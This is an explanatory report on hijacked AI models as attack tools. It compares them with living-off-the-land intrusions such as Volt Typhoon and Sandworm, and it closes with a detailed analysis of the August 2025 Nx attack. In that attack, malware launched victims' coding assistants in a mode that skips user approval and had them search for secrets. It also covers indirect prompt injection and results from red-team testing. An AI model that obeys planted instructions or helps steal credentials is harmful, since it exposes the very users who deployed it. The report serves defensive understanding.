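# Hijacked AI models as attack tools: the comparison with living-off-the-land intrusions

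## What it means to hijack a deployed model

Organizations and individuals now deploy AI models that can read their files, search their mail and start programs on their computers. An attacker who gains control of such a model can have it hunt for passwords, copy documents or write code, without supplying a model of their own. A hijacked model is one deployed by or for the victim that an attacker has taken over for their own use. Criminals have done this in several public cases. Security researchers often compare the practice with living off the land, an older style of intrusion for which there are standard defenses.

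### Living off the land and fileless attacks

Living off the land means carrying out an intrusion with legitimate tools already present on the victim's system. For instance, Windows ships with PowerShell, a scripting tool that administrators use to manage machines, and an intruder with access to a machine can use it too. *Identifying and Mitigating Living Off the Land* (2024), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies of four allied countries, explains that attackers favor these tools because they are already installed and trusted, so their use looks like ordinary administration, and because attackers save the expense of building custom ones. The standard defenses therefore rely more on detailed logs, narrow permissions and a record of normal activity than on recognizing bad files.

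A fileless attack leaves little or no malicious program on disk for a scanner to find. Zeltser's *The History of Fileless Malware* traces the term to the summer of 2001, when the antivirus company Kaspersky applied it to Code Red, a worm that existed only in the memory of the web servers it infected. Later writers also used it for malware that hides its code in the Windows registry, a settings database stored on disk. Microsoft's *Fileless threats* says there is no single definition and classifies fileless threats by how much they use the disk, from malware that never writes a file to malware that needs files but leaves nothing useful in them for a scanner.

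Fileless attacks and living-off-the-land attacks overlap but are not the same. Code Red was fileless, but it exploited a flaw in the server software and didn't need the victim's administrative tools. An intruder who uses the victim's own remote-management software to install ransomware is living off the land but leaves a file behind. Attacks through AI models can fall in between. Malware that prompts an assistant to search the disk may itself be an ordinary script in an ordinary file. That file contains a plain-English request instead of search code, so a scanner trained on malicious code has less to recognize.

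### Agents, tool calls and planted instructions

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it read files, run programs or send messages. The surrounding software gives the model a list of available tools. To use one, the model writes a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format to do something such as open a file or search a mailbox. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. This cycle repeats until the task is finished.

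The emails, web pages and documents that an agent opens enter the same stream of text as its user's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, and the agent follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's system puts hidden text in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so.

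Databases have a similar problem, in which an attacker types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Web developers can fix this completely by passing the form's contents separately from the command, so that no input can become an instruction. Language models have no such separation. David C explains that a model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no built-in difference between instruction and data, so the problem may never go away entirely. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls this kind of attack on a model "agent hijacking" when it makes an agent take harmful actions. That use of "hijacking" is narrower than the one above, since an attacker can also take over a model without planting any text.

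### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file for its debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write in a system directory so that it could record statistics on its own use. The same directory held the company's billing records. When a customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite it because the compiler had permission to write there.

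The compiler had permission to access that file for an unrelated reason, and used it on behalf of a customer who had no such permission. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters", and it had no way to indicate whose authority it was using for each action. He argued that checking file names would never fix this, since the company would have to foresee every sensitive file. His remedy was a capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The customer would hand over a token for the output file, but would have no token for the billing records.

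David C places language models in the same category but considers them worse, calling them "inherently confusable" deputies. Engineers could fix the compiler by making it state which authority it was using. A model may also misidentify the source of an instruction, in which case labeling the authority helps only if something outside the model enforces it. He considers the worst case to be whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools.

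### Four routes to someone else's model

Attackers have four main ways of putting a deployed model to use, and they differ in what the attacker must have beforehand.

*Malware calls an assistant on the machine.* The attacker gets a malicious program onto the victim's computer by ordinary means, and the program sends a request to an AI assistant the victim has already installed. The Nx attack of August 2025 worked this way, reaching developers through a poisoned software package.

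An attacker can redirect an agent just by planting text where the agent will read it, without directly running anything on the victim's system. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* tested the possible consequences in simulated workplaces. CAISI staff were frequently able to make an agent run an untrusted program, send out a user's cloud files or write personalized phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet.

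*An intruder uses an on-device model,* which runs on the user's own computer without calling a remote service. In *Living Off the LLM*, Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory with a small model that wrote the malicious parts of a program on the spot. The requests never reach an outside provider that could notice or block them.

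*An outsider uses an exposed service or a stolen key.* Some owners leave a model server open to the internet, and others lose the secret key that gives access to a paid model account. Using either without permission is called LLMjacking. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, October 2026) describes an AI agent built to run an entire cyberattack without a human. The agent takes over exposed models and, according to *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026), uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. The owner of the hijacked model may not be the target of the attack.

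Hardy's story fits planted text best, because the attacker has no authority over the victim's files and uses the agent's authority instead. Malware on a developer's laptop usually runs with the user's permissions already, so the assistant adds authority only where it holds logins that the malware lacks. Otherwise the attacker mostly uses the assistant to do work, such as figuring out where the passwords are likely to be on an unfamiliar disk. An on-device model does the same sort of work, and a stolen key provides computing time that somebody else pays for.

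All four differ from attacks in which criminals use AI through their own accounts or on their own machines. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), for example, in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, tracked campaigns in which attackers deployed autonomous agents to automate intrusions across several platforms. The *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) from CrowdStrike, a large US security company, found that attacks by adversaries who use AI rose 89% in 2025. Such figures don't measure hijacking alone, because they also include criminals who pay for a chatbot to polish phishing emails.

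It can be hard for a victim to tell whether an attack used a hijacked model. CrowdStrike also describes LAMEHUG, malware that a Russian state-linked group used against Ukrainian government bodies in 2025. It prompted a language model for commands to collect system information and documents, much as malware might prompt a victim's assistant. But the model was on a public hosting service and did not belong to the victim, so nobody's deployed model had been hijacked. The agent in Poireault's account is a mixed case, because the attackers wrote the agent but took the models from strangers.

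### Who drew the comparison

The comparison with living off the land is at least a year older than the commentary on the Nx attack that often gets credit for it. *Living off Microsoft Copilot* (Bargury, Sharbat and colleagues, 2024), presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, examined how an intruder who is already inside could use Microsoft's workplace assistant. The researchers reported from their own demonstrations that the assistant could find sensitive data, help take it out without generating logs, and write phishing messages to the victim's colleagues.

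The Nx attack was a real intrusion in which malware used developers' AI assistants. Paul McCarty, a researcher who had analyzed the malware, described this in Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) as an evolution of living off the land. The Oak Ridge researchers made the same comparison for on-device models that October. In SecurityWeek's *Living off the AI*, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks extended it to agents in general and the connectors that link them to company data.

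Zeki Turedi, CrowdStrike's field chief technology officer for Europe, made the strongest version of this argument in July 2026. In ITPro's *AI agents could make living off the land attacks ‘much more dangerous’*, he argued that companies give agents the full privileges of a human user, and that an agent can in theory reach every part of an organization's systems, while PowerShell has a more limited reach. This seems right about some deployments but too strong as a general claim, because PowerShell also runs with its user's privileges. The difference is in the agent's connectors, which can give one program access to mail, documents, code and customer records. The company that deploys the agent decides how many connectors it has.

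The evidence offered with the warning is also weaker than it appears. ITPro cites CrowdStrike's finding that attackers exploited legitimate AI tools at dozens of organizations, and CrowdStrike (2026), announcing its annual report, puts the number above 90. The report itself gives a matching number only for one incident, in which more than 90 customers had systems running the malicious Nx code. The figure therefore probably describes a single campaign, and the assistant may not have followed the code's instructions on every system that ran it.

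The comparison is imperfect in one respect. PowerShell executes a valid command the same way every time, but a model may refuse a request it judges harmful or give a different answer on a second try. Oesch and colleagues add that the intruder cannot choose which model will be on the machine, and they suggest that organizations treat a model's tendency to refuse as a security feature.

### The attacker's expected gain

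Whether hijacking pays depends on several things that discussions tend to run together. A simple product keeps them apart:

expected gain = chance of access × chance the model obeys × chance it completes the task × value of what it can reach

Each chance assumes that the previous step has succeeded. Access means getting a request to the model by any of the four routes. Obeying means that the model tries to carry out the request, and completing means that the attempt works. Reach is the data, accounts and systems that the model's permissions let it touch; with a stolen key and no tools attached, the attacker gets the model's own output. The product leaves out the attacker's costs and the risk of discovery. It also includes everything obtained through the model, so for malware already on a machine, the result should be compared with what an ordinary script would have found. The model may add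 little, since CrowdStrike saw no meaningful gain in effectiveness from LAMEHUG over traditional malware.

Published tests rarely measure the middle two factors separately. In the CAISI experiments, a hijack counted as successful only if the agent finished the attacker's task, so the attack success rate is the chance that the agent obeys multiplied by the chance that it then completes the task. A low rate may mean that the model resisted, or that it followed the attacker's instructions but failed to complete the task. A better model would help the defender if the low rate came from resistance, but might help the attacker if it came from failed attempts, because the better model could complete the task.

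The success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Across five tasks, with a model from October 2024, CAISI measured an average success rate of 57% with one attempt at each task and 80% with 25. If every attempt at every task had an independent 57% chance, all 25 would fail less than once in a billion times, and the success rate would be almost 100%. The measured 80% suggests that the tasks differed a good deal, with attacks succeeding almost at once on some and hardly ever on others, even after many attempts.

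It follows that "attackers gain more from more capable models" is really four claims, and they need separate evidence.

Access does not depend directly on a model's capability, though people install useful models on more machines. Greater capability could raise or lower obedience, because a better model may follow planted instructions more faithfully or be better at recognizing them. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They hijacked every model at least once, but the number of successful attacks did not consistently rise or fall with capability. Capability most plausibly helps the attacker with completion, but only on hard tasks, since a model that already lists files without error cannot get much better at it. Reach depends on the permissions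 that the owner grants. Owners may well grant more to a model they find more competent, but they can choose not to.

These factors can offset each other, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of gaining access to an agent whose reach is worth $100,000. The agent obeys the attacker 40% of the time and, when it obeys, completes the task half the time, so the attacker's expected gain is $2,000. If the owner switches to a more capable model that obeys only 20% of the time but then completes 90% of the tasks, the expected gain falls slightly, to $1,800. If the owner then trusts the new model with three times as much value, the expected gain rises to $5,400.

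## Attacks that use a system's own tools, and the defenses built against them

Intruders used their victims' own software against them long before organizations installed AI assistants. In one well-documented case, a Chinese group stayed inside US infrastructure networks for years while doing very little. In another, a Russian group used the victim's own control software to help cut off electricity in Ukraine.

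### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 the United States and four allies disclosed that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had entered networks across US critical infrastructure. CISA's *People's Republic of China State-Sponsored Cyber Actor Living off the Land* (2023) explains that using built-in administration tools disguised the group's activity, let it avoid security products that raise an alert when a new program appears, and left little trace in the logs that Windows keeps by default. The group also routed its traffic through hacked home and small-office routers near the victim, so that connections seemed to come from local internet providers.

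A second advisory, CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), reported that US agencies had confirmed intrusions at multiple organizations, mainly in communications, energy, transportation and water. At some of these organizations, the group had kept its access for at least five years. The choice of targets didn't fit ordinary espionage, and the agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a future crisis or war.

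The group typically began by studying an organization's network, security measures and staff habits. It usually got in through a flaw in an internet-facing device such as a router or firewall, then obtained an administrator's password and logged in to other machines much as the administrator would. It copied the database of user accounts and scrambled passwords from a central server and could try to crack the passwords elsewhere.

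After that it mostly waited. At one victim it probably copied the password database from three servers over four years, which would have kept its stolen logins up to date. At another it had moved into a control system and could have reached a second one.

Volt Typhoon used built-in tools for much of its activity but brought in others when it needed them. The 2023 CISA advisory lists a customized tunneling program, a well-known password-stealing tool and web shells, which are small programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely. A 2024 government fact sheet published through IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, therefore slightly overstates the case when it says that the group does not rely on malware to keep its access or carry out its activity.

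### Sandworm's attack on a Ukrainian substation

Sandworm, a hacking group that works for Russian military intelligence, was more destructive. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) describes an incident that their company, Mandiant, investigated in late 2022. Sandworm was in the victim's network by June 2022 and may have had access to the system controlling the victim's substations for up to three months.

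On October 10 the group ran a utility that came with the victim's control software, MicroSCADA, and gave it a file of commands. Mandiant couldn't recover the file but believes it contained commands to open the substations' circuit breakers, which would cut the current. An unplanned power outage followed, just as Russia began several days of missile strikes on infrastructure across Ukraine, including in the victim's city.

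Using the victim's software probably saved Sandworm a lot of work. Proska and colleagues estimated from a date stamp on one of the attackers' scripts that the group might have developed this part of the attack in as little as two months. They thought the group could quickly develop similar attacks on other manufacturers' control systems. The attack was also easier because the victim ran an outdated version of MicroSCADA that accepted outside commands through an interface the manufacturer has turned off by default since 2014.

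Sandworm lived off the land for only part of the operation. It had installed a web shell and a tunneling program to gain and keep access, and two days after the outage it released a wiper, a program that destroys data, on the victim's office network. The wiper did not affect the control system, where it would have helped cover the group's tracks. The investigators suspected that different people within Sandworm had failed to coordinate.

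### Why scanners missed it

A traditional antivirus scanner compares files with a list of signatures, which are fingerprints or fragments of code from known malware. A Windows administration tool matches nothing on that list. It also carries Microsoft's digital stamp, which proves that nobody has altered it, and some security products trust stamped files automatically. The scanner is right that the file isn't malicious, but whether its use is part of an attack depends on who is running it and why, which the file doesn't show.

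Newer products known as endpoint detection and response (EDR) watch what programs do as well as what they contain. These should do better, but according to CISA's 2024 joint guidance, EDR vendors may assume that built-in tools are safe, and administrators worried about interruptions to their work ask for exceptions. Lists of suspicious file names and server addresses don't help much either, because an attacker can easily change both.

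CISA's red teams test the defenses of government networks, and those of other organizations that request it, by attacking them. The teams often use publicly known living-off-the-land techniques, which defenders rarely detect. The assessments showed how an intruder could take over an organization's whole Windows network with little or no investment in tools. Many of the organizations had no record of what normal activity looked like, and others had more alerts than their analysts could review.

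These techniques are publicly documented. Volunteers maintain a catalogue of Windows programs that attackers can misuse, called LOLBAS (Living Off The Land Binaries, Scripts and Libraries). Similar catalogues cover Unix, macOS and Windows drivers. Defenders use these catalogues to decide which programs to watch, and attackers can read them too.

### How common it is, and how antivirus products did

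In *Survivalism*, Barr-Smith, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues (2021) were the first to measure living off the land in Windows malware on a large scale. They gathered 31.8 million files, most of them malicious, and obtained reports on how about 16 million behaved on isolated test machines. They counted a file as living off the land if it ran at least one legitimate tool from a list based largely on LOLBAS and the contents of a Windows system folder.

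On average, 9.41% of ordinary malware used the system's own tools, compared with 26.26% of samples from advanced groups, many of them state-sponsored. A few malware families relied on the technique heavily, while most used it rarely or never. Both percentages are probably too low, because some malware hides its malicious activity when it detects a test machine. They also leave out human intruders typing commands, as Volt Typhoon's did.

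The researchers then tested ten popular antivirus products on up-to-date Windows 10 machines. Against each product, they used each of six legitimate Windows tools to start a program that let an outsider control the machine. The products caught 4 of the 60 attacks. The researchers sent the vendors their evidence and repeated the same attacks nine months after the first tests. This time the products caught 25. Three products now blocked all six attacks, and two still blocked none.

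Even that improvement was smaller than it looks. The researchers disguised or replaced the malicious program in some of the 25 blocked attacks, without changing how the Windows tool was used, and 19 got through. Counting both versions, an attack succeeded in 54 of the 60 combinations. Several vendors had apparently taught their products to recognize the particular program in the test rather than the suspicious use of the tool. The study doesn't show which product is best, the researchers warn, because results vary with settings and environment.

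Some vendors had a good reason for holding back. Barr-Smith and colleagues found the same behavior in 2.05% of harmless programs, and in both harmless software and malware, the most common purpose was to use one program to run another. Suppose one in every 1,000 programs on a company's computers is malicious. An alarm that went off whenever a program used one of these tools would then produce more than 200 false alarms for every piece of malware it caught, and few security teams would leave it on.

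More recent figures are much higher, but they come from companies that sell protection. Bitdefender's *2025 Cybersecurity Assessment* (2025) reports that 84% of major attacks used living-off-the-land techniques. In an article for The Hacker News (2025), the company said it examined 700,000 security incidents, following the whole chain of commands in each, and that "major" meant high-severity incidents. It added that people carry out most modern attacks by hand.

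The 9% and 84% figures measure different things, so they don't show that the technique became nine times as common. Barr-Smith and colleagues counted individual malware files, most of which do only one small job. Bitdefender counted whole incidents, in which an intruder may run dozens of commands, and one use of a built-in tool was enough to include an incident in the 84%. Selecting severe incidents probably raised the share further, because the intruders in those incidents got far enough to look around.

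CrowdStrike found that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, up from 51% in 2020. This measure differs from the earlier ones. It includes intruders who log in with a stolen password, and would presumably exclude Sandworm's operation, which used a wiper. Still, all of these figures suggest that a defense that only looks for malicious files will miss many intrusions.

### Detailed logs and a record of normal activity

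The joint guidance states that no foolproof solution exists and recommends combining several partial ones. It begins with logs because the other detection methods depend on them. A useful log records which program ran, who ran it and the exact instructions they gave it. The instructions are essential because the name of an administration tool gives little indication of whether its user was fixing a printer or collecting passwords.

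Windows can record these details but doesn't record all of them by default. Some cloud providers charge extra for more detailed logs, and older machines and network devices may not be able to produce them. The volume of logs is also a problem. For organizations that can't record everything, the 2023 advisory suggests starting with machines that face the internet and those that check passwords.

Intruders also delete logs, as Volt Typhoon did selectively. The standard defense is to copy each log entry immediately to a separate server where nobody can alter it. If an intruder later clears the log on the original machine, the copy survives, and the clearing itself is a warning sign. But a person or program still has to notice the relevant entry among millions of harmless ones.

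Defenders keep a behavioral baseline, a record of what each user, program and machine normally does, and look for departures from it. A typical office worker never opens a command prompt, so it is worth investigating when an accountant's login opens one. A word processor has little reason to start a scripting tool, and a database should receive requests from the server in front of it, not from somebody's laptop. None of these events proves an attack by itself, so analysts look for several that fit together.

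Baselines work best when behavior is regular, which it often isn't. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals love this little-known Microsoft tool a lot* cites Bitdefender data in which PowerShell appeared on 73% of computers, far more than just those of administrators. Automated maintenance programs also add noise, because they regularly do powerful and odd-looking things. CISA therefore advises organizations to choose a small set of administration tools and block or flag the rest, which narrows the range of normal activity and makes it easier to describe.

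A patient intruder can also imitate normal behavior. CISA reports that Volt Typhoon may have avoided using some stolen logins outside working hours so it wouldn't trigger alerts. Also, if an organization starts recording normal behavior in the third year of a five-year intrusion, the baseline will include the intruder's habits.

### Limits on programs and scripts

Allowlisting lets a computer run only the programs on an approved list, whereas a virus scanner blocks programs known to be bad. Allowlisting therefore stops new malware even if no antivirus company has seen it. Windows has two built-in systems for this, AppLocker and Windows Defender Application Control, and administrators can write rules based on a program's publisher, name, version or location.

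This would be a good defense against the programs that Volt Typhoon and Sandworm brought with them. It would do much less against the tools already on the system, since those are usually approved. Many of the programs in LOLBAS can start other code, so an attacker may be able to use an approved program to run an unapproved one. The Center for Internet Security's *Living off the Land* notes that attackers can get around Microsoft's application controls this way.

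Stricter rules help, such as allowing only administrators to use a particular tool. But CISA's red teams often found such tools open to all users, along with overly broad exceptions for a remote-administration program that IT staff used every day. They also found that some organizations' network rules allowed every internet address belonging to a large cloud provider, even though an attacker can rent a server there.

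Blocking a scripting tool completely may be impractical where administrators depend on it, so Windows also lets them restrict PowerShell. Its Constrained Language Mode keeps basic commands available but removes the features that let a script call low-level Windows functions or load its own code. Administrators usually combine this mode with allowlisting, so that only approved scripts get the full language.

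The restriction stops many ready-made attack scripts, which depend on those deeper features. It is less useful against an intruder who only wants to list files and users, because ordinary administrators need to do that too. The Center for Internet Security adds that attackers can bypass or switch off PowerShell's restrictions in some configurations. For control software like the kind Sandworm used, Proska and colleagues similarly recommend using a read-only mode where possible and blocking commands from outside programs.

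Another defense examines scripts as they run. Attackers often scramble a script so that a scanner finds nothing recognizable in the file, but PowerShell must unscramble it before running it. At that point, a Windows feature called the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) passes the readable version to the antivirus program. AMSI is one of the few defenses designed specifically for fileless attacks, and it works even when the script arrives over the network and never exists as a file.

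But the antivirus program still has to recognize what it receives. Microsoft's product, which uses AMSI, caught two of the six attacks in the first round of the *Survivalism* tests and all six in the second. Despite this improvement, the success of the altered attacks across the products suggests that this sort of recognition can be fragile. AMSI also receives only what cooperating software sends it. And if a script contains only ordinary administrative commands, reading it may not reveal that an intruder wrote it.

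### Limits on accounts and networks

Least privilege means giving each user, program or agent only the access its task needs. Unlike the defenses above, it doesn't require anyone to tell a malicious command from a legitimate one. If a receptionist can't read the payroll, an intruder using the receptionist's login can't either, whatever commands they run. CISA recommends granting administrator rights only for a specific job and a limited time. It also recommends allowing the most powerful accounts to log in only to the central servers they manage, so that fewer machines hold passwords an intruder could use to take over those accounts.

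Limiting privileges can't fully protect a system, because some accounts have to be powerful. Volt Typhoon went after these accounts, often by exploiting software flaws that gave it extra privileges. Remote-management products need high privileges to work, and many can run commands on every computer in a company. Accounts used by automated programs often have more access than they need and no second login check. Low privileges also don't stop every step of an attack, since some of the commands Volt Typhoon used to survey a machine required no administrator rights.

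Network segmentation applies the same idea to machines. The owner divides the network into parts and allows only necessary traffic between them, so an intruder in the office network can't connect directly to the equipment that runs a power station. A stolen password then works in fewer places. Blocked attempts to cross between parts also give useful warning of an intrusion, since legitimate users seldom have a reason to try.

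But organizations rarely manage to separate the two completely, because engineers and managers need data from the other side. Each permitted connection is a possible route for an intruder with the right login. Sandworm reached the substation controls through a hypervisor, a system that runs several virtual computers on one physical machine, which hosted the control server. Proska and colleagues recommend strong segmentation between such servers and the office network, required logins, and giving each account only the access it needs. All three are long-standing advice, and the victim's control software was no longer supported.

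These last two defenses are dull but seem important. Logs, baselines and script scanning all depend on judging whether an action looks wrong, and attackers who live off the land try to make their actions look normal. Limits on access still hold when that judgment fails. Each defense may work differently against a hijacked AI model, since a model may have legitimate access to several parts of a network at once.

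### Where the skill comes from

In all of these attacks, people had to work out the steps, and the tools carried them out as specified. The utility Sandworm used to open circuit breakers would also have closed them on command. To use it, the group had to find the control server, understand what the utility was for and write commands in a specialized programming language. Volt Typhoon had to learn how each victim's network was laid out and which accounts mattered.

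Attackers who live off the land usually use a system's tools as their makers intended. When Barr-Smith and colleagues checked how malware used Windows tools, fewer than 2% of the uses relied on unintended functions. The rest relied on intended ones, such as changing settings or stopping other programs. *Living off the Land*, a paper from Broadcom, which owns the Symantec security business, states that every attack of this kind begins with at least one command that the attacker supplies.

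Launching an attack doesn't always take much skill. Malware developers can put the right commands into a program and sell it to people who couldn't have written them, and the public catalogues save a lot of research. But a packaged attack is limited to the choices its developer prepared for, and it may fail on a network the developer didn't anticipate. Volt Typhoon instead adapted its methods to each victim, which took time and people.

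A better system tool doesn't help an unskilled intruder much. If Microsoft made PowerShell twice as fast, an intruder who didn't know where a company kept its passwords still wouldn't know. But an AI model can accept a goal, such as finding those passwords, and choose the steps itself. When it does, the victim's own software supplies some of the skill.

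## The Nx attack of August 2025: malware that called its victims' coding assistants

On August 26, 2025, an attacker published poisoned versions of Nx, a free tool that programmers use to build and test large software projects. Malware in these versions stole passwords and access keys, as malware often does, but it also prompted the victim's own AI coding assistant to help look for more. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware* (2025) describes this as probably one of the first documented cases of its kind. Researchers could measure the attack unusually well because the malware uploaded its results to public web pages.

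### How the poisoned releases reached developers

Nx's developers distribute it through npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, where it gets about six million installs a week. They used a secret token to publish there. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity* (2025), the project's own account of the attack, that the attacker stole this token through an automated check on GitHub, the site where Nx keeps its code. Anyone can propose a change to the code, and the check inspected the title of each proposal. When the attacker submitted a title that contained commands, the check ran them with the project's permissions instead of the attacker's. This made the check a confused deputy, much like the Tymshare compiler.

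According to Snyk, an AI coding assistant probably wrote the flawed check, only five days before the attack. Nx had quickly deleted it from the main copy of its code, but Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) explains that it survived in older copies, where the attacker could still use it. (Okta blames phishing for the break-in, but Nx's investigation points to this flaw.)

The attacker used the token to publish 19 malicious versions of eight packages, according to *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack* (McCarty, 2025). Nx says these were available for four hours, while Snyk says 5 hours and 20 minutes. Most of the difference arises because Snyk's figure runs until Nx's publishing access was shut off, although Snyk's timeline shows that npm removed the packages after 4 hours and 12 minutes.

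Installing a poisoned version was enough to run the malware, because npm packages can start a script on installation. Some victims received a malicious version without choosing to install it, because Nx's add-on for the code editor VS Code fetched it automatically. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* shows that the Nx team discovered this more than three hours after its publishing tokens were revoked, and needed another five hours to release a corrected add-on.

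The poisoned packages lacked a provenance signature, a record of which system built a package. The Nx team could tell from this that the packages hadn't come from its normal release process, but npm let people install them anyway. Nx has since stopped using publishing tokens of this sort, and a person must now approve each release with a second login check.

### What ordinary code stole

The malware worked only on Linux and macOS. GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches public code for leaked passwords, found that 85% of infected systems were Macs. The malware used ordinary code to collect the victim's GitHub and npm tokens, along with the computer's environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start and that often include passwords.

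The malware then used the GitHub token to create a public repository (a shared project folder) in the victim's account and uploaded everything there. Wiz believes the attacker did this to avoid setting up a server, which limited their exposure. This was itself a form of living off the land. The data was so lightly encoded that anyone who found it could read it. The malware also altered the victim's startup files so that the computer shut down whenever the user opened a new command window.

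GitHub disabled the repositories on the morning of August 27, after about eight hours. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that more than 1,700 users had leaked secrets by then, and puts the total at over 2,000 unique, verified secrets. GitGuardian counted 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 repositories, and about half of them still worked when it checked.

Each of the 1,700 users lost at least a GitHub token, because the malware needed one to create the repository. Other people may have run the malware and leaked nothing, because it saved their secrets to their own disk but had nowhere to upload them. Nobody knows how many there were, and the measurements below exclude them.

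### The search left to the assistants

The malware checked the computer for three command-line coding assistants: Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the assistant in a mode that skips requests for the user's approval, and asked it to search for sensitive files.

The assistant had a small part in the theft, since it only had to write a list of file locations. Ordinary code then read the list, copied the files and uploaded them with the other stolen data. The assistant contributed some judgment about where to look, but it gave the malware no new access to the disk.

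The attacker kept revising the instructions. Wiz found at least three versions and Okta at least four, although the attacker published all the poisoned releases of the main Nx package in just over two hours. One revision seems intended to make the request look legitimate, but assistants refused it more often. Snyk's timeline and Wiz's list of versions together show that two releases published one minute apart had different instructions. The attacker may have been running an experiment, but could equally have made a mistake in a hurry.

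### Where the searches failed

Wiz collected the uploads from more than 1,000 cases and worked out where the searches failed. About half of the victims had at least one of the three assistants installed. Some of these assistants couldn't do anything because the account had run out of credit, the login didn't work, or Claude needed the user's approval before starting in the permissive mode.

Almost a quarter of the interactions with Claude ended in a refusal. Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often. But Gemini's default settings confine it to a working folder, which stopped almost a quarter of its interactions.

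Other searches ran but found nothing useful. In many cases, across all three assistants, the search covered only Nx's own folder, so the malware uploaded the same 14 or 15 harmless Nx files. Wiz concludes that the AI search succeeded in stealing data in under a quarter of cases.

These figures can't be multiplied together because they are shares of different things. The first is a share of victims. The next two are shares of interactions, and one victim could have several interactions by installing Nx more than once or by having several assistants. The last is a share of "cases", which Wiz doesn't define. The term probably covers the whole sample, including cases with no assistant, because Wiz also reports stolen files in 250 cases, and 250 is just under a quarter of "over a thousand".

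If so, the search produced stolen files for roughly half of the victims who had an assistant, a better result for the attacker than "under a quarter". If "cases" means only victims who had an assistant, the search failed more than three times out of four. The 250 cases may also include some that yielded only harmless Nx files, in which case fewer searches were useful to the attacker.

A similar problem affects the figures for each assistant. Wiz says that roughly 15% had Gemini and 5% had Amazon Q, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all victims or only of those with an assistant. This matters less, because on either reading more than nine in ten victims with an assistant must have had Claude, given that roughly 15% had two or more assistants and 1% had all three. Claude's refusals therefore probably stopped more searches than Gemini's folder limits did.

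GitGuardian's figures suggest the attacker had less success. It found an assistant on 33% of compromised systems. Of the 366 systems where the malware targeted an assistant, only 95, or 26%, ended up with the list of files. The malware couldn't copy files without that list, so 95 is hard to reconcile with Wiz's 250. The two companies collected different sets of uploads, and GitGuardian published its figure on August 28, two days into the attack. Wiz's later count may therefore be more complete, but I would not put much weight on either number alone.

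GitGuardian suggested that many of the assistants had refused, some on the explicit grounds that the request looked like password theft. Wiz's breakdown indicates that many searches failed for other reasons, such as an unpaid account or the wrong folder.

### How much the assistants found

The 250 cases produced over 20,000 files, an average of about 80 each. Wiz found fewer than 100 unique valid secrets in them, less than one for every 200 files. Most were keys for AI services, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, or for cloud platforms, such as Amazon's and Microsoft's. The malware also looked for cryptocurrency wallets, but Wiz had not seen any cryptocurrency stolen.

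The assistants' contribution amounted to at most about 5% of the more than 2,000 verified secrets in the whole incident. This comparison is a little rough, since the assistants' figure comes from Wiz's sample and the total may cover more victims. But scaling the sample from 1,000 cases to all 1,700 users would still leave the assistants' share below 10%.

There are two reasons not to dismiss that share completely. It counts all secrets equally, though a key to a company's cloud account may be worth far more than a hobbyist's GitHub token. Ordinary code had also already taken the secrets that sit in the same place on nearly every developer's machine, so the assistants were searching for what was left. It would be best to compare the assistants with an ordinary search script given the same job, but the figures from Wiz and GitGuardian can't show how many of the 100 secrets such a script would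 have found.

### The second wave

The stolen GitHub tokens led to much more damage than the assistants did. On August 28 an attacker began using the tokens to log in to victims' accounts and make private repositories public. This may not have been the original attacker, since the tokens had been publicly visible for hours. Wiz counted at least 480 affected accounts, two-thirds of them belonging to organizations, and over 6,700 exposed repositories, including more than 700 from one organization.

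GitGuardian counted more repositories, 10,767, and found 82,901 secrets in them. Of these, 11,168 were valid, more than a hundred times the number Wiz attributes to the AI search. The attacker needed only a simple script to expose them. A third, smaller wave began on August 31, when somebody used two compromised accounts to publish over 500 repositories belonging to a single organization.

Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked on the morning of August 28, about a day after GitHub disabled the repositories containing the first uploads. Almost 80% did on the evening of August 29. GitHub then canceled them in bulk, and by the evening of August 30 only about 5% remained valid. The npm tokens lasted longer. Over 40% of them, almost 100, still worked when Wiz published its follow-up.

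Many companies didn't know their secrets had leaked, because the malware had uploaded them to employees' personal accounts, which don't appear in company logs. Nx had left warnings in the repositories, but these often didn't reach anyone responsible for security. Wiz contacted more than 50 of the most affected organizations, and the vast majority said this was the first they had heard of the leak.

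### Flexibility and reliability

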